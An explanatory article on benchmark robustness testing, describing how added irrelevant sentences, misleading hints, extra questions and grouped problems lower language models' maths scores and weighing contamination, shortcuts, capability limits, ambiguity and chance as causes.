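# Adding distractors and hints to benchmark questions: why scores fall and what the fall shows

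## What the test does and what a falling score could mean

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with accepted answers, and a language model's score is usually the percentage it answers correctly. Developers use these scores to compare models and to show that a new one has improved. Researchers who doubt a score can check it by adding text that should make no difference, such as an irrelevant fact, a second question or a wrong suggestion, and running the same model again. The score often falls, but the reason is harder to establish because several different faults, some in the model and some in the test, produce the same drop.

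### What a score measures

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and broke each one into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, and a metric that scores the task. Their worked example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems used in many of the experiments with added text. Its phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, its task is answering short word problems, and its metric is an exact match with the accepted answer. Going from a score on that metric to a claim about reasoning requires an inference, and psychologists call the soundness of such an inference construct validity. About half of the reviewed articles (53.4%) contained any evidence for it.

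Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 problems with 1,000 reserved for testing, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. The team estimated that fewer than 2% contain errors serious enough to spoil the problem. The set was hard for the models of 2021. From their results with ordinary fine-tuning, Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated that a model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of it, and their largest had 175 billion. By June 2024 the best models had reported scores above 95%, according to Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Researchers tend to call a benchmark saturated at that level and blame the remaining errors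 on faulty items, although *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) points out that some of those errors are real model failures.

A score of 95% on a grade-school maths benchmark does not by itself show that a model can do the maths. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare the problem to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through it and the other by seeing the answer key beforehand. An examiner cannot tell the students apart by their marks alone, and someone testing a language model usually cannot inspect its training data to check.

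In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from public code repositories. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the reference fix or the wording of some tasks from memory. Engineers also audited 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. So leaked answers were raising scores while faulty tasks were lowering them.

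### One item and what a tester can add to it

A problem in the style of GSM8K might read, "Mara picks 14 apples on Monday and 9 on Tuesday, then gives away 5. How many are left?" The accepted answer is 18. This unaltered version is the clean item. A tester adds a distractor or hint to a copy of each item, runs the model on both versions, and subtracts its accuracy on the altered items from its accuracy on the clean ones. If a model gets 95% of the clean items right and 80% of the altered ones, the drop is 15 percentage points.

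| Insertion | Text added to the Mara item | A likely wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant fact | Her brother picks 7 pears. | 25, from adding the pears |
| Ambiguous fact | Four of the apples are bruised. | 14, from discarding the bruised ones |
| Distractor question | Also, how many days are there in three weeks? | 21, from answering the other question |
| Misleading hint | Her teacher says that the answer is 23. | 23, the total before Mara gives any away |
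| Filler | The orchard lies behind the school, beside a quiet road. | None in particular |

The drop means little unless the insertion is answer-preserving, meaning that a careful reader would still answer 18. The sentence about pears clearly meets this condition, and GSM-IC, an early set of altered GSM8K problems, consists of additions of roughly that sort. The one about bruised apples is less clear. Mara does still have 18 apples, but a reader might think she would throw some out. Parts of GSM-NoOp, a later and better-known set, raise the same doubt.

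A distractor question doesn't change the maths problem, but it gives the model a second task. It can also cause scoring errors. The program that Zhang and colleagues used takes the last number in a reply as the model's answer, so a model that correctly answered 18 apples and then 21 days would be marked wrong.

A solver who stops one step early gets 23, the hinted answer, so some models will give it even without the teacher's hint. Testers therefore often look only at items that the model gets right without the hint, and report the share on which it moves to the hinted wrong answer, called the switch rate. Filler serves as a control. If adding a sentence about the orchard lowers accuracy as much as adding the pears does, the drop is not specific to the pears.

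### Why the score might fall

Suppose a model answers 18 to the clean item and 25 once the pears are added. One possible cause is contamination, meaning that benchmark items, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (Xu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more broadly and grades exposure by severity, from material on the same topic up to the full items with their answers. A model that has memorised the Mara item may rely on its exact wording to reach 18, so a new sentence in the middle can lead it to a wrong answer.

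This argument is incomplete because the insertion leaves the right answer at 18, so a model that still recognises the problem can give 18 from memory without processing the added text about pears. Contamination can therefore cause a drop or hide one. A contaminated model can also have real ability. Zhang and colleagues wrote 1,205 new problems to match GSM8K and found models from 2024 or earlier that did up to 8% worse on them. Phi-2 did 6% worse but still solved more than half of the new problems. The leading models of the time showed little sign of a drop.

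A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on typical items without the reasoning the item is meant to test. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an image classifier that seems to recognise cows but fails when the cow isn't on grass. They also trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which each shape always appeared in the same corners. The network learned to rely on the corners, so it did well on new pictures with the old layout but no better than guessing once the layout changed.

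A shortcut that works for the Mara item is to add what people pick, subtract what they give away, and use every number. It gives 18 on the clean item and 25 on the version with the pears. The evidence that schoolchildren do something similar is mixed. The review *Word problems* reports that extra information lowers pupils' accuracy because they believe that every number in a problem has a use. But in *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems*, pupils in grades 3 to 6 did not find problems with irrelevant numbers significantly harder than standard ones.

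Whether a case counts as contamination or a shortcut can depend on the definition. Angulo and colleagues use "distributional" contamination for cases where an item is new but its template is so common in training data that the model can skip the reasoning. If contamination covers only the items themselves and close copies, these cases are shortcuts. Keeping the test set secret does not help under either definition, because the training data already contains the template.

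A capability limit is a lasting inability to do part of the task, whether or not the model saw the item in training. Here, the main part in question is telling relevant information from irrelevant. A model with this limit could not set the pears aside even if something prompted it to check, whereas a model using a shortcut might. Headlines about such tests tend to favour this explanation, which is the hardest to establish. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn against assuming that failing a test of an ability always shows that the ability is missing. They draw on the distinction in cognitive science between competence, what a system can do under ideal conditions, and performance, what it does on a given occasion.

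One of their cases closely resembles the tests discussed here. Language models had done well on letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, saw performance fall, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in a list, which those models did badly without a tool for running code. If they were right, shuffling the alphabet added a second task to the one being tested. A model can also fail a problem when it must answer at once but solve it when it can write out its steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that neither passing nor failing a single test proves whether a model has a capacity.

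A score could also fall because the model read the problem sensibly and the tester did not. People expect one another to say things that matter. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) describes two accounts of this expectation. The philosopher Paul Grice made "be relevant" a maxim of cooperative conversation, and Sperber and Wilson built a theory on the listener's presumption that an utterance is worth the effort of processing. Someone who reads about four bruised apples in a three-line problem may well assume that they matter, decide that Mara throws them out, and answer 14. Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues (2024) defend this kind of reading in *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math*, arguing that maths problems are messages between people and that information that is not logically needed can properly affect how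 someone interprets them.

Their experiments do not test distractors, so they support the argument only indirectly. They had GPT-4o write a word problem from an equation and then recover the equation from the problem. It returned the two sides in their original order 52% of the time and in reversed order 0.2% of the time, which suggests that the model detects choices of presentation that make no mathematical difference. The argument seems right for the bruised apples, but it is much weaker for the pears, because it is hard to read the problem in a way that turns her brother's pears into Mara's apples.

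Finally, a score can fall by chance. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can yield 18 on one run and 25 on the next. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each of 100 items right, its score will vary between about 84% and 96% from run to run, even when the items stay the same. A three-point drop on a set that size therefore doesn't show that changing the items lowered the score. Yet only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

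Several of these explanations can contribute to a single drop. A model may have memorised some of the items, solve most of the others with the every-number rule, and get a few more wrong because of ambiguous insertions that would also confuse a person. Angulo and colleagues recommend that testers choose their alterations before scoring anything and report the clean and altered scores with intervals. A difference within chance variation is then no evidence of a learned template, and they call a larger one evidence but not proof.

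### Two early experiments

The method is older than today's language models. The two best-known early studies examined small neural networks, each trained for one kind of question. Their figures are therefore a poor guide to how a current model would do, but their designs remain more useful.

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added one sentence to the end of each paragraph in SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which each answer is a span of text from the paragraph. A program wrote the sentence by replacing names, numbers and adjectives in the question with similar or opposite ones, inventing an answer of the right type, and combining the two into a statement. Crowdworkers then fixed the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the real answer. In one paragraph, John Elway is the quarterback who was 38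 in Super Bowl XXXIII. After Jia and Liang added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", a model that was strong at the time changed its answer from Elway to Dean.

The average F1 score across sixteen models, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. This is a worst-case figure because it uses, for each question, whichever of up to five added sentences lowered the score most. With one sentence chosen at random, the models' average fell to about 46.6. People's average fell from 92.6 to 79.5 in the worst case and to 89.2 with a random sentence. The random version gives the fairer comparison, a loss of about 29 points for the models and 3.4 for people.

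Noise cannot account for a gap like that over 1,000 questions. A faulty test is also unlikely, since a manual check of 100 failures found only one inserted sentence that could pass as an answer to the question. In the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6% of failures took the wrong answer from the inserted sentence, compared with 27.3% of failures by people. This fits a shortcut in which the models pick the sentence that shares the most words with the question. Training one model on altered paragraphs raised its score from 34.8 to 70.4, but apparently by teaching it to skip the last sentence. When Jia and Liang moved the inserted sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different invented answers, the retrained model scored 39.2.

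Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, added phrases with no content to questions. They first estimated how much each word of a question contributed to a network's answer, and found that a network for questions about images relied on generic words such as "what", "how" and "many". They then built prefixes from such words. Adding "in not a lot of words" cut accuracy from 61.1% to 35.5%, and two similar prefixes each lowered it slightly more. The often-quoted low of 19% counts a question as correct only if the network answers it correctly with each of the three prefixes.

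Control prefixes such as "answer this", made of words that the network gave little weight, left accuracy between 49.8% and 55.7%. Almost any added phrase therefore lowered accuracy by about 5 to 11 points, and the rest of the drop depended on the particular words. Combining four phrases lowered the accuracy of a second network, which answered questions about tables, from 33.5% to 3.3%, while the controls lowered it to 27.1%.

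The table network also had a fault that showed up without any inserted phrase. When asked which nation had won the most gold medals, it picked the first row, which was correct because the table happened to list nations by rank. Its accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23% when Mudrakarta and colleagues ran it on altered versions of the tables, so some of its right answers on the clean items had come from the tables' layout.

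## Writing irrelevant facts into a problem

The sentence about the brother's pears is one of thousands that a tester could add to the Mara item without changing its answer. Some would mislead a model far more often than others, and some would come close to changing the answer. The table shows the main choices in writing such a sentence.

| Choice | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Her brother picks 7 pears. | Her brother wears size 7 shoes. |
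| Number | Her brother picks 7 pears. | Her brother picks some pears. |
| Person | Mara is 7 years old. | Tom is 7 years old. |
| Size of the number | Her brother picks 7 pears. | Her brother picks 7,000 pears. |
| Amount | One sentence about pears | Three sentences, about pears, plums and cherries |
| Position | Just before the question | At the start of the problem |

An irrelevant sentence must contain a number to expose a model that uses every number in the text. A number of similar size to the others, such as 7 pears, leads to a believable wrong answer, 25, whereas 7,000 pears lead to 7,018, which a model that checks its work might catch. Sentences about Mara herself are the riskiest for the tester. If she also picks 7 pears, "How many are left?" could mean apples or all the fruit, so 25 becomes a defensible answer. Her age is safer, because few readers would think it should be added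 to the number of apples.

The position of irrelevant facts matters for two reasons. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), which adds unconnected rules to logic puzzles, cites earlier work in which models often did worse when the relevant information was in a less favourable place. Also, if the irrelevant facts are always in the same place, a model can learn to ignore that place, as Jia and Liang's retrained network apparently did with the last sentence.

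### GSM-IC and its templates

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, varied three of these choices systematically. They took 100 problems from GSM8K and wrote sentence templates with blanks for a name and a number. For a problem about Jeanne's fairground tickets, an on-topic template has somebody riding a number of kilometres to the bus station, and an off-topic one gives somebody's shoe size. The name is either new or built from one in the problem, such as "Jeanne's neighbour". They count a number as similar in size if it is within a factor of ten of some number in the problem or its solution.

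Combining the options produced 58,052 altered items, each with one extra sentence just before the question. The team checked by hand that the added sentences were acceptable English and didn't change the answer, then tested two now-outdated OpenAI models on a sample of 4,000 altered items. When the prompt included one example worked step by step, code-davinci-002 scored 95.0% on the unaltered items and 72.4% on the altered ones. When the prompt had it first split each problem into smaller questions, its score fell from 94.0% to 77.5%.

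The next table gives accuracy in per cent for each kind of sentence.

| Inserted sentence | code-davinci-002, step by step | code-davinci-002, smaller questions | text-davinci-003, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| On topic / off topic | 63.1 / 80.7 | 70.8 / 83.4 | 63.3 / 72.9 |
| Name from the problem / new name | 68.3 / 76.6 | 77.0 / 78.2 | 68.7 / 68.1 |
| Similar number / very different number | 70.2 / 74.6 | 77.2 / 77.8 | 67.2 / 69.6 |

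Topic made the largest difference in all three columns. The name mattered for one combination of model and prompt and hardly at all for the others, and the size of the number mattered little. The models often used the irrelevant number in the calculation, as the every-number rule predicts, but they also made other kinds of errors. In a problem about the yearly cost of soap, a sentence about a neighbour's shampoo caused the model to leave out the fact that each bar lasted two months, although it never used the neighbour's number.

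Adding even a sentence about shoe size lowered code-davinci-002's score by about 14 points with the step-by-step prompt. GSM-IC has no filler condition, so it is hard to say how much of the drop came from the sentence's content. The choice of problems may also have enlarged the drop. Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved, so the clean scores include some lucky successes that a small change of wording could undo. On a broader set of GSM8K problems, the same model and prompt scored about 60%.

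They also counted the problems that a model solved in every altered version. With the step-by-step prompt, the count was 6 out of 100. This is a strict measure because each problem appeared in about 40 versions. A model with an independent 98% chance of solving each version would solve all 40 less than half the time.

Two simple remedies helped. The first was self-consistency, in which the model answers the same problem several times and the most common answer is used. With 20 answers per problem, the step-by-step prompt scored 96.0% on clean items and 88.1% on altered ones, so the drop shrank from about 23 points to 8. For the prompt with smaller questions, it shrank from about 17 points to 6. Much of the original drop therefore came from errors the model made on some attempts but not most, and such errors are poor evidence for a capability limit.

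The other remedy was a line in the prompt telling the model it could ignore irrelevant information. It raised accuracy on altered items from 72.4% to 77.8% with the step-by-step prompt and from 77.5% to 80.6% with the other prompt. A line that said only to solve grade-school maths problems had no significant effect, so the gain came from mentioning irrelevant information. Putting a distractor into the worked example gave a similar gain. None of these remedies eliminated the drop in accuracy. Testers should decide beforehand whether the prompt will warn the model, because a test with the warning measures something different from a test without it.

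### A distractor category in GSM-Plus

*GSM-PLUS* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) alters the 1,319 GSM8K test problems in eight ways, one of which is adding distractors. GPT-4 wrote the altered versions and people corrected them. Across all eight kinds of change, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 93.25% to 85.58%, while people scored 96.77% on the originals and 98.75% on the altered set. These totals also include changes such as new numbers, reversed questions and missing facts, so they do not measure the effect of distractors alone. The 25 models tested did worse with distractors than with rewording or new numbers, but all date from 2024 or earlier.

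The published example shows a type of distractor that GSM-IC lacks. Janet, who sells her ducks' eggs, feeds two to her parrot, and a neighbour then gives her two replacements. The equivalent for Mara would be a friend who borrows 2 apples and returns them. A model that uses every number here, with the right signs, still gets 18. Such a sentence tests whether the model can follow an event and its reversal, but it is a poor test of whether the model can leave a number out.

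### Setting the amount with a graph of quantities

GSM-IC adds only one irrelevant sentence to a problem, so it cannot show what happens as more are added. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSM-DC, a benchmark built to test this. A program generates each problem from a graph, in which each point is a quantity and each arrow runs from one quantity to another that depends on it.

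For the Mara item, arrows would run from Monday's 14 apples and Tuesday's 9 to the total of 23, and from that total and the 5 given away to the 18 left. Those quantities form the solution path. The program then adds quantities outside it, such as the brother's pears, which might be two fewer than Tuesday's apples. An arrow may run from the apples to the pears but never from the pears back to the path, so the answer cannot change. Finally, the program uses templates to turn each relation into a sentence and shuffles the relevant and irrelevant sentences together.

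This design lets the tester set the exact number of distractors and check a model's working as well as its answer. A reply passes the step check only if every equation is correct and uses quantities that the model has already defined. It passes the path check if it includes every required relation and no irrelevant quantity. A model that worked out the number of pears would fail the path check even if it never used that number.

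Yang, Huang and colleagues tested six models on 100 problems per condition, with one to fifteen distractors. On problems that needed five steps, the share of replies in which every step was correct fell from 43% to 19% for Grok-3-Beta and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1, both 2025 models that now have successors. Final-answer accuracy also declined but stayed relatively high, so the step figures don't measure the drop in benchmark score.

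They also report that the error rate E grows roughly as a power of the number of distractors m, E ∝ m^δ. For Grok-3-Beta, the exponent δ rises from about 0.11 on two-step problems to 0.49 on five-step ones. The second value does not fit the figures above. Going from one distractor to fifteen with an exponent of 0.49 would multiply the error rate by nearly four, and Grok-3-Beta's started at 57%, so it would exceed 100%. Distractors may well do more harm on longer problems, but the formula is a loose description at best.

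Two features of GSM-DC complicate the comparison with ordinary word problems. All arithmetic is modulo 5, so only the remainder after division by five counts; for example, 4 × 4 equals 1. This rule was meant to prevent errors with large numbers, but it causes other errors. In one published failure, GPT-4o-mini followed the right path but gave 3 − 4 as 0 instead of 4. Adding fifteen sentences also makes a problem much longer, and GSM-DC has no condition with filler text to control for length.

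Scores may not fall evenly as distractors are added. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) mixed misleading passages into long contexts and found that the first 10% of them caused a disproportionate share of the total loss across the models and datasets tested. A tester who compares only contexts with no misleading passages and contexts with many would miss this.

### Training on strong distractors

Because a program generates the problems, Yang, Huang and colleagues could also produce enough for training. They trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 30,000 problems of up to 15 steps. The copies differed in how many distractors their training problems contained: none, few, a medium number, many, or a mixture.

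The copy trained without distractors got all the steps right in 82.0% of clean test problems and 35.9% of those with distractors. The copy trained with many distractors scored 82.3% and 78.0%, so this training cut the drop from 46 points to 4 without lowering the score on clean problems. The copy trained with only a few distractors also had a small drop, from 67.3% to 64.8%, but it had become worse at clean problems.

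On problems of 16 to 22 steps, longer than any in training, the best copy scored only 18.6% with distractors and 19.9% without them, so length was the main obstacle.

The 46-point drop therefore did not show a lasting limit on the ability of a model this size to tell relevant from irrelevant quantities, at least in problems of this kind. The result may not carry over to other problems, because one generator wrote both the training and the test problems, with the same vocabulary and sentence patterns. The shuffling rules out the possibility that the model just learned to skip the last sentence, but it could have learned other regularities that would not help with the pears.

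### Three kinds of distractor in DistractMath-BN

Natural-sounding distractors tend to involve things already in the problem. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026), in *†DAGGER*, sorted them into three types and added them to Bangla versions of two sets of maths word problems, MGSM and MSVAMP. The resulting benchmark, DistractMath-BN, has 3,685 items with an average of 2.7 distractors each. In the Mara item the types would look like this:

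- **Related entity:** Her brother picks 7 apples.
- **Orthogonal attribute:** Each apple weighs 150 grams.
- **Null-effect event:** She plans to pick 6 more on Wednesday, but it rains and she stays at home.

Related entities caused the most errors, with error rates of 46% to 94% depending on the model. The ranges were 24% to 81% for orthogonal attributes and 27% to 86% for null-effect events. These are total error rates, so they include problems that a model would have failed without the added facts. The order still agrees with GSM-IC, where sentences closer to the topic caused more errors.

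Some of the related-entity errors may be due to ambiguous questions. In one published item, Julia plays tag with 18 children on Monday and 10 on Tuesday, and the question is how many more she played with on Monday. The added fact is that 15 more children came to the field to play on Tuesday. A reader could reasonably wonder whether she played with them too.

The table shows four of the results on the MSVAMP problems. The last column gives the average length of a reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, before and after the distractors were added. Qwen 3 8B is a reasoning model, trained to write out long working before it answers.

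| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | With distractors (%) | Drop (points) | Tokens per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 53.7 | 13.0 | 40.7 | 336 to 710 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72.3 | 48.7 | 23.6 | 518 to 612 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.1 | 66.9 | 14.2 | 1,802 to 3,534 |
| Gemma 3 12B with DAGGER training | 78.8 | 66.8 | 12.0 | 237 to 356 |

Qwen 3 8B lost fewer points than the ordinary models, but its replies were several times longer than theirs and nearly doubled in length when distractors were present. Qwen 2.5 7B had the smallest drop, 3.2 points on the MGSM problems, but it solved only 26.4% of the clean items, so the small drop doesn't show that it is robust.

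The reasoning models may have missed some answers because of a 7,168-token cap. Qwen 3 8B reached the cap without answering a question about how far a man called Pancho walks in a week. Al Nazi and colleagues attribute this partly to the added walking times. But much of the model's working dealt with a contradiction already in the clean version of the question, where Pancho walks 20 miles a day and then 10 miles a day "except for weekends".

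DAGGER is a method for reducing the drop. It trains a model to reply with a graph like those in GSM-DC, labelling each quantity as relevant or not. An ordinary program then calculates the answer from the relevant quantities. The larger Gemma model came close to Qwen 3 8B's accuracy with about a tenth of the tokens, although its training problems had no added distractors. When Al Nazi and colleagues repeated the first stage of training without the relevance labels, accuracy with distractors fell from 65.4% to 60.4%, while accuracy without them barely changed. Part of the benefit therefore came from making the model label each quantity's relevance. All the models in the table are small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

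### Unrelated sentences that fit any problem

At the other extreme, the added text has no connection to the problem, so a tester can attach it to any item. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) tried three such additions on 225 maths problems from several sources. In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, the error rate of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 tripled from 1.5% to 4.5%, a rise of only three percentage points. A smaller model trained on R1's outputs reached 8.0%, 2.83 times its usual rate.

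The comparison may also be unfair because the higher figures count a problem as failed if any of the three additions led to a wrong answer, which gives the model three chances to fail. If R1's error rate on a single attempt is 1.5%, three attempts with harmless text would produce at least one error about 4.4% of the time. The same calculation for the smaller model gives about 8.2%.

Measuring each addition separately avoids this problem and shows smaller effects. R1's error rate was 1.0 to 2.0 times its usual rate, depending on the addition, and the smaller model's was 1.24 to 1.94 times. The cat fact that gave the paper its title left R1's error rate unchanged. R1's errors rose most with a question that suggested a possible answer, which makes it a misleading hint.

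Reply length changed as well as accuracy. With the additions, 16.2% of R1's replies were at least twice as long as its replies to the original problems. A tester who records only right and wrong answers would miss this increase, just as they would miss the longer replies in DistractMath-BN.

### Hand-written, templated and model-written distractors

People who write distractors by hand can fit each one to its problem and notice when it makes the question ambiguous, as a sentence about Mara's own pears could. But the work is slow, and some writers' sentences may be much more distracting than others'. Li and colleagues required annotators to pass a 24-item trial first, and had at least three people label a tenth of the variations to check that their labels agreed.

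Templates make it easy to produce thousands of items and to change one factor at a time, which let Shi and colleagues separate the effect of topic from those of name and number. But the added sentences can sound out of place. *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) quotes an item from an earlier set in which a pet shop sells cats while its humidity rises from 50% to 70%. Once a model or a pupil has learned that humidity never matters, the sentence no longer works as a distractor. Graph-built problems give a stronger guarantee of the correct answer than templates filled in by hand, but their prose is even stiffer.

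A language model can write distractors that suit the story. Yang, Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo add an irrelevant condition to each GSM8K problem and then check its own work in several rounds. For example, it added the number of slices in a medium pizza to a problem about large and small ones. Llama 2 7B's score fell 21.8 points on the new problems, compared with about 6 on two earlier sets, and Yang, Li and colleagues take the larger drop as a sign that their problems are of higher quality. The drop could equally be larger because some added sentences change the correct answer. The model's reported score of 62% without distractors is also puzzling, because Li and colleagues measured 13.4% for Llama 2 7B on GSM8K.

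The rejected drafts show how easily an added fact can change the answer. In one, Betty is saving for a wallet and her grandparents give her another $2, which reduces the amount she still needs from $5 to $3. The checking model caught that change, but it also rejected a problem about lottery tickets because of a "3-digit serial number" that appears nowhere in the problem.

Some accepted additions don't change the answer but give the solver more work. The example in the writing prompt is a restaurant bill with a service fee that applies only above $26. The bill comes to less, so the fee is irrelevant, but a solver has to work out the total before ruling out the fee. Errors on such an item could come from this extra step.

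Human review catches some of these faults, at rates that vary widely. Li and colleagues' annotators revised 18.85% of what GPT-4 wrote, in some cases because a supposed distractor affected the answer. Al Nazi and colleagues checked their items with GPT-4.1 and then with a native Bangla speaker, and kept 3,685 of 3,750. The items they kept included the sentence about 15 more children on the field.

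## Adding extra questions, documents or conversation

A tester can add much more than a sentence. The Mara item could share its prompt with five other maths problems, follow a long chat about holiday plans, or come with a page about apple farming. These additions can lower a score in ways that a sentence about pears can't. If the model has a second question to answer, it may work through the Mara item less thoroughly. A long answer to the added question can also use up the output limit, the maximum number of tokens the model may write, before the model reaches the Mara item. The model may also answer the added question instead of the scored one.

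Every such addition also makes the prompt longer, and length can lower accuracy by itself. Each possible cause needs its own control.

| Possible cause of the drop | Control |
|---|---|
| A longer prompt | Use filler of the same length instead |
| Effort spent on a second task | Keep the second question but tell the model not to answer it |
| The output allowance | Raise the limit, and count cut-off replies separately |
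| Answering the wrong question | Repeat the scored question at the end, and ask for labelled answers |
| Misleading content | Use an unrelated document of the same length instead |

### Several problems in one prompt

In *REST*, Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) grouped problems from seven existing benchmarks and asked 34 models to answer every problem in a group. With groups of three, one prompt contains problems 1, 2 and 3, the next contains 2, 3 and 4, and so on, wrapping round at the end. Every problem therefore appears three times, once in each position. The score is the percentage of all these answers that are correct, so each problem is both scored and a distractor for the others in its group.

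Each group held 3 to 12 problems from GSM8K, 3 to 9 from MATH500 (a harder set of 500 problems) or 2 to 5 from AIME (a competition for strong American school pupils). The table gives percentage accuracy on problems asked alone, then the average across group sizes. All the models date from 2025 or earlier and now have successors.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
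| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.2 / 96.2 | 97.0 / 92.1 | 81.7 / 52.5 | 68.8 / 37.2 |
| o4-mini | 93.7 / 93.1 | 90.0 / 82.4 | 73.3 / 49.7 | 80.0 / 41.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 89.2 / 91.3 | 97.2 / 69.9 | 76.7 / 26.6 | 71.7 / 16.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 95.5 / 95.5 | 94.6 / 89.0 | 72.9 / 52.5 | 51.7 / 33.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 89.5 / 89.1 | 93.0 / 66.8 | 54.2 / 16.5 | 35.4 / 11.4 |

Grouping problems barely affected these models on GSM8K, but they all lost at least 18 points on both AIME sets. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on R1's outputs, scored 54.2% on AIME 2024 when given problems one at a time, 35.0% when given them in pairs, and 5.8% when given them in groups of five.

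The output limit explains little of the drop for the two distilled models in the table. Reasoning models were allowed 32,000 tokens however many problems they had to solve. When Pan and colleagues raised the limit to 128,000 for these two, the models' AIME 2024 scores changed by less than half a point.

How a model divides its effort among the problems seems to matter more. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B often wrote at great length about the first problem in a group, while models that did better kept their early answers shorter. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters, for example, both scored 83.4% on MATH500 problems asked alone. In groups of nine, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 22.4%, while L1-Qwen-1.5B-Max, which was trained to keep its working short, scored 67.1%.

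Models also answered earlier problems more accurately than later ones, and did better overall when the easy problems came first. A tester who always puts the scored item last would therefore measure a larger drop than one who puts it first. REST avoids this bias by rotating every problem through every position.

Pan and colleagues sorted the errors on AIME 2024 into six types:

- **Output truncation:** the reply reaches the token limit.
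- **Endless repetition:** the model writes the same phrase over and over.
- **Format violation:** the answer is not in the required format.
- **Question omission:** the model never works on one of the problems.
- **Summary error:** the model solves a problem but leaves its answer out of the final list.
- **Reasoning error:** the working contains a mistake.

DeepSeek-R1 failed mainly by omitting problems or making reasoning errors. Pan and colleagues attribute 42% of the loss in performance to these two types of failure, but the figure fits better as a share of all answers, since R1 got about 47% of its answers wrong and other errors were rare. For Light-R1-7B, a much smaller model, truncation and repetition together made up 48.9%. Testers can't tell whether a model could have solved a problem it omitted, so they should count omissions separately if they want to measure mathematical ability.

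The scoring program also caused some of the drop. Pan and colleagues found no format violations in the four models whose errors they sorted, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score on one benchmark rose by 5 points when they used a language model instead of fixed rules to pick out the answers. With nine problems in each prompt, Nemotron-Nano-8B scored 82.2% on MATH500 but only 34.9% on the much easier GSM8K. This gap is hard to explain by mathematical ability, so the model must have had some other problem with the GSM8K prompts, such as skipping problems or presenting its answers in a way the program missed.

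### Whether grouping rescues a contaminated benchmark

Pan and colleagues propose REST partly as a response to contamination and saturation, since testers could group old problems instead of writing new ones. Grouping makes old benchmarks hard again and separates models that had nearly tied. On MATH500, the 7B and 32B distilled models were 1.6 points apart when problems were asked alone and 22 points apart when they were grouped.

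The claim about contamination has much less support, because the experiments don't compare models that had seen the problems with models that hadn't. A model can still recall a memorised answer when the problem is part of a group. Memorisation may even help more in a group, since recalling an answer takes fewer tokens than working it out.

The results for DeepSeek-R1 allow a rough check of whether the drop depends on earlier exposure to the problems. R1 came out in January 2025, shortly before that year's AIME, so its training data could have included the 2024 problems but not the 2025 ones. Its score fell by nearly the same amount on both, 29 points for 2024 and 32 for 2025, so there is no sign that exposure affects the size of the drop. A high score on grouped problems could still come partly from memory, and a low score may only show that the model is bad at handling several problems at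 once.

REST also has no condition with filler text and none with extra problems that the model may ignore. It therefore can't separate the effect of reading extra problems from the effect of solving them.

### Problems to ignore and small tasks to do

Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, placed up to 50 short problems in a prompt but asked for the answer to only one. They repeated that question at the end, so it was clear which one to answer. They tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

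On arithmetic word problems, average accuracy was 89.3% with one problem in the prompt, 87.8% with ten, 86.8% with twenty and 75.3% with fifty. Extra problems that a model may ignore therefore did little harm in prompts of up to twenty problems. The drop varied widely between models. From one problem to fifty, Qwen3-14B lost 1.5 points and Llama 3.1 8B lost 30.5.

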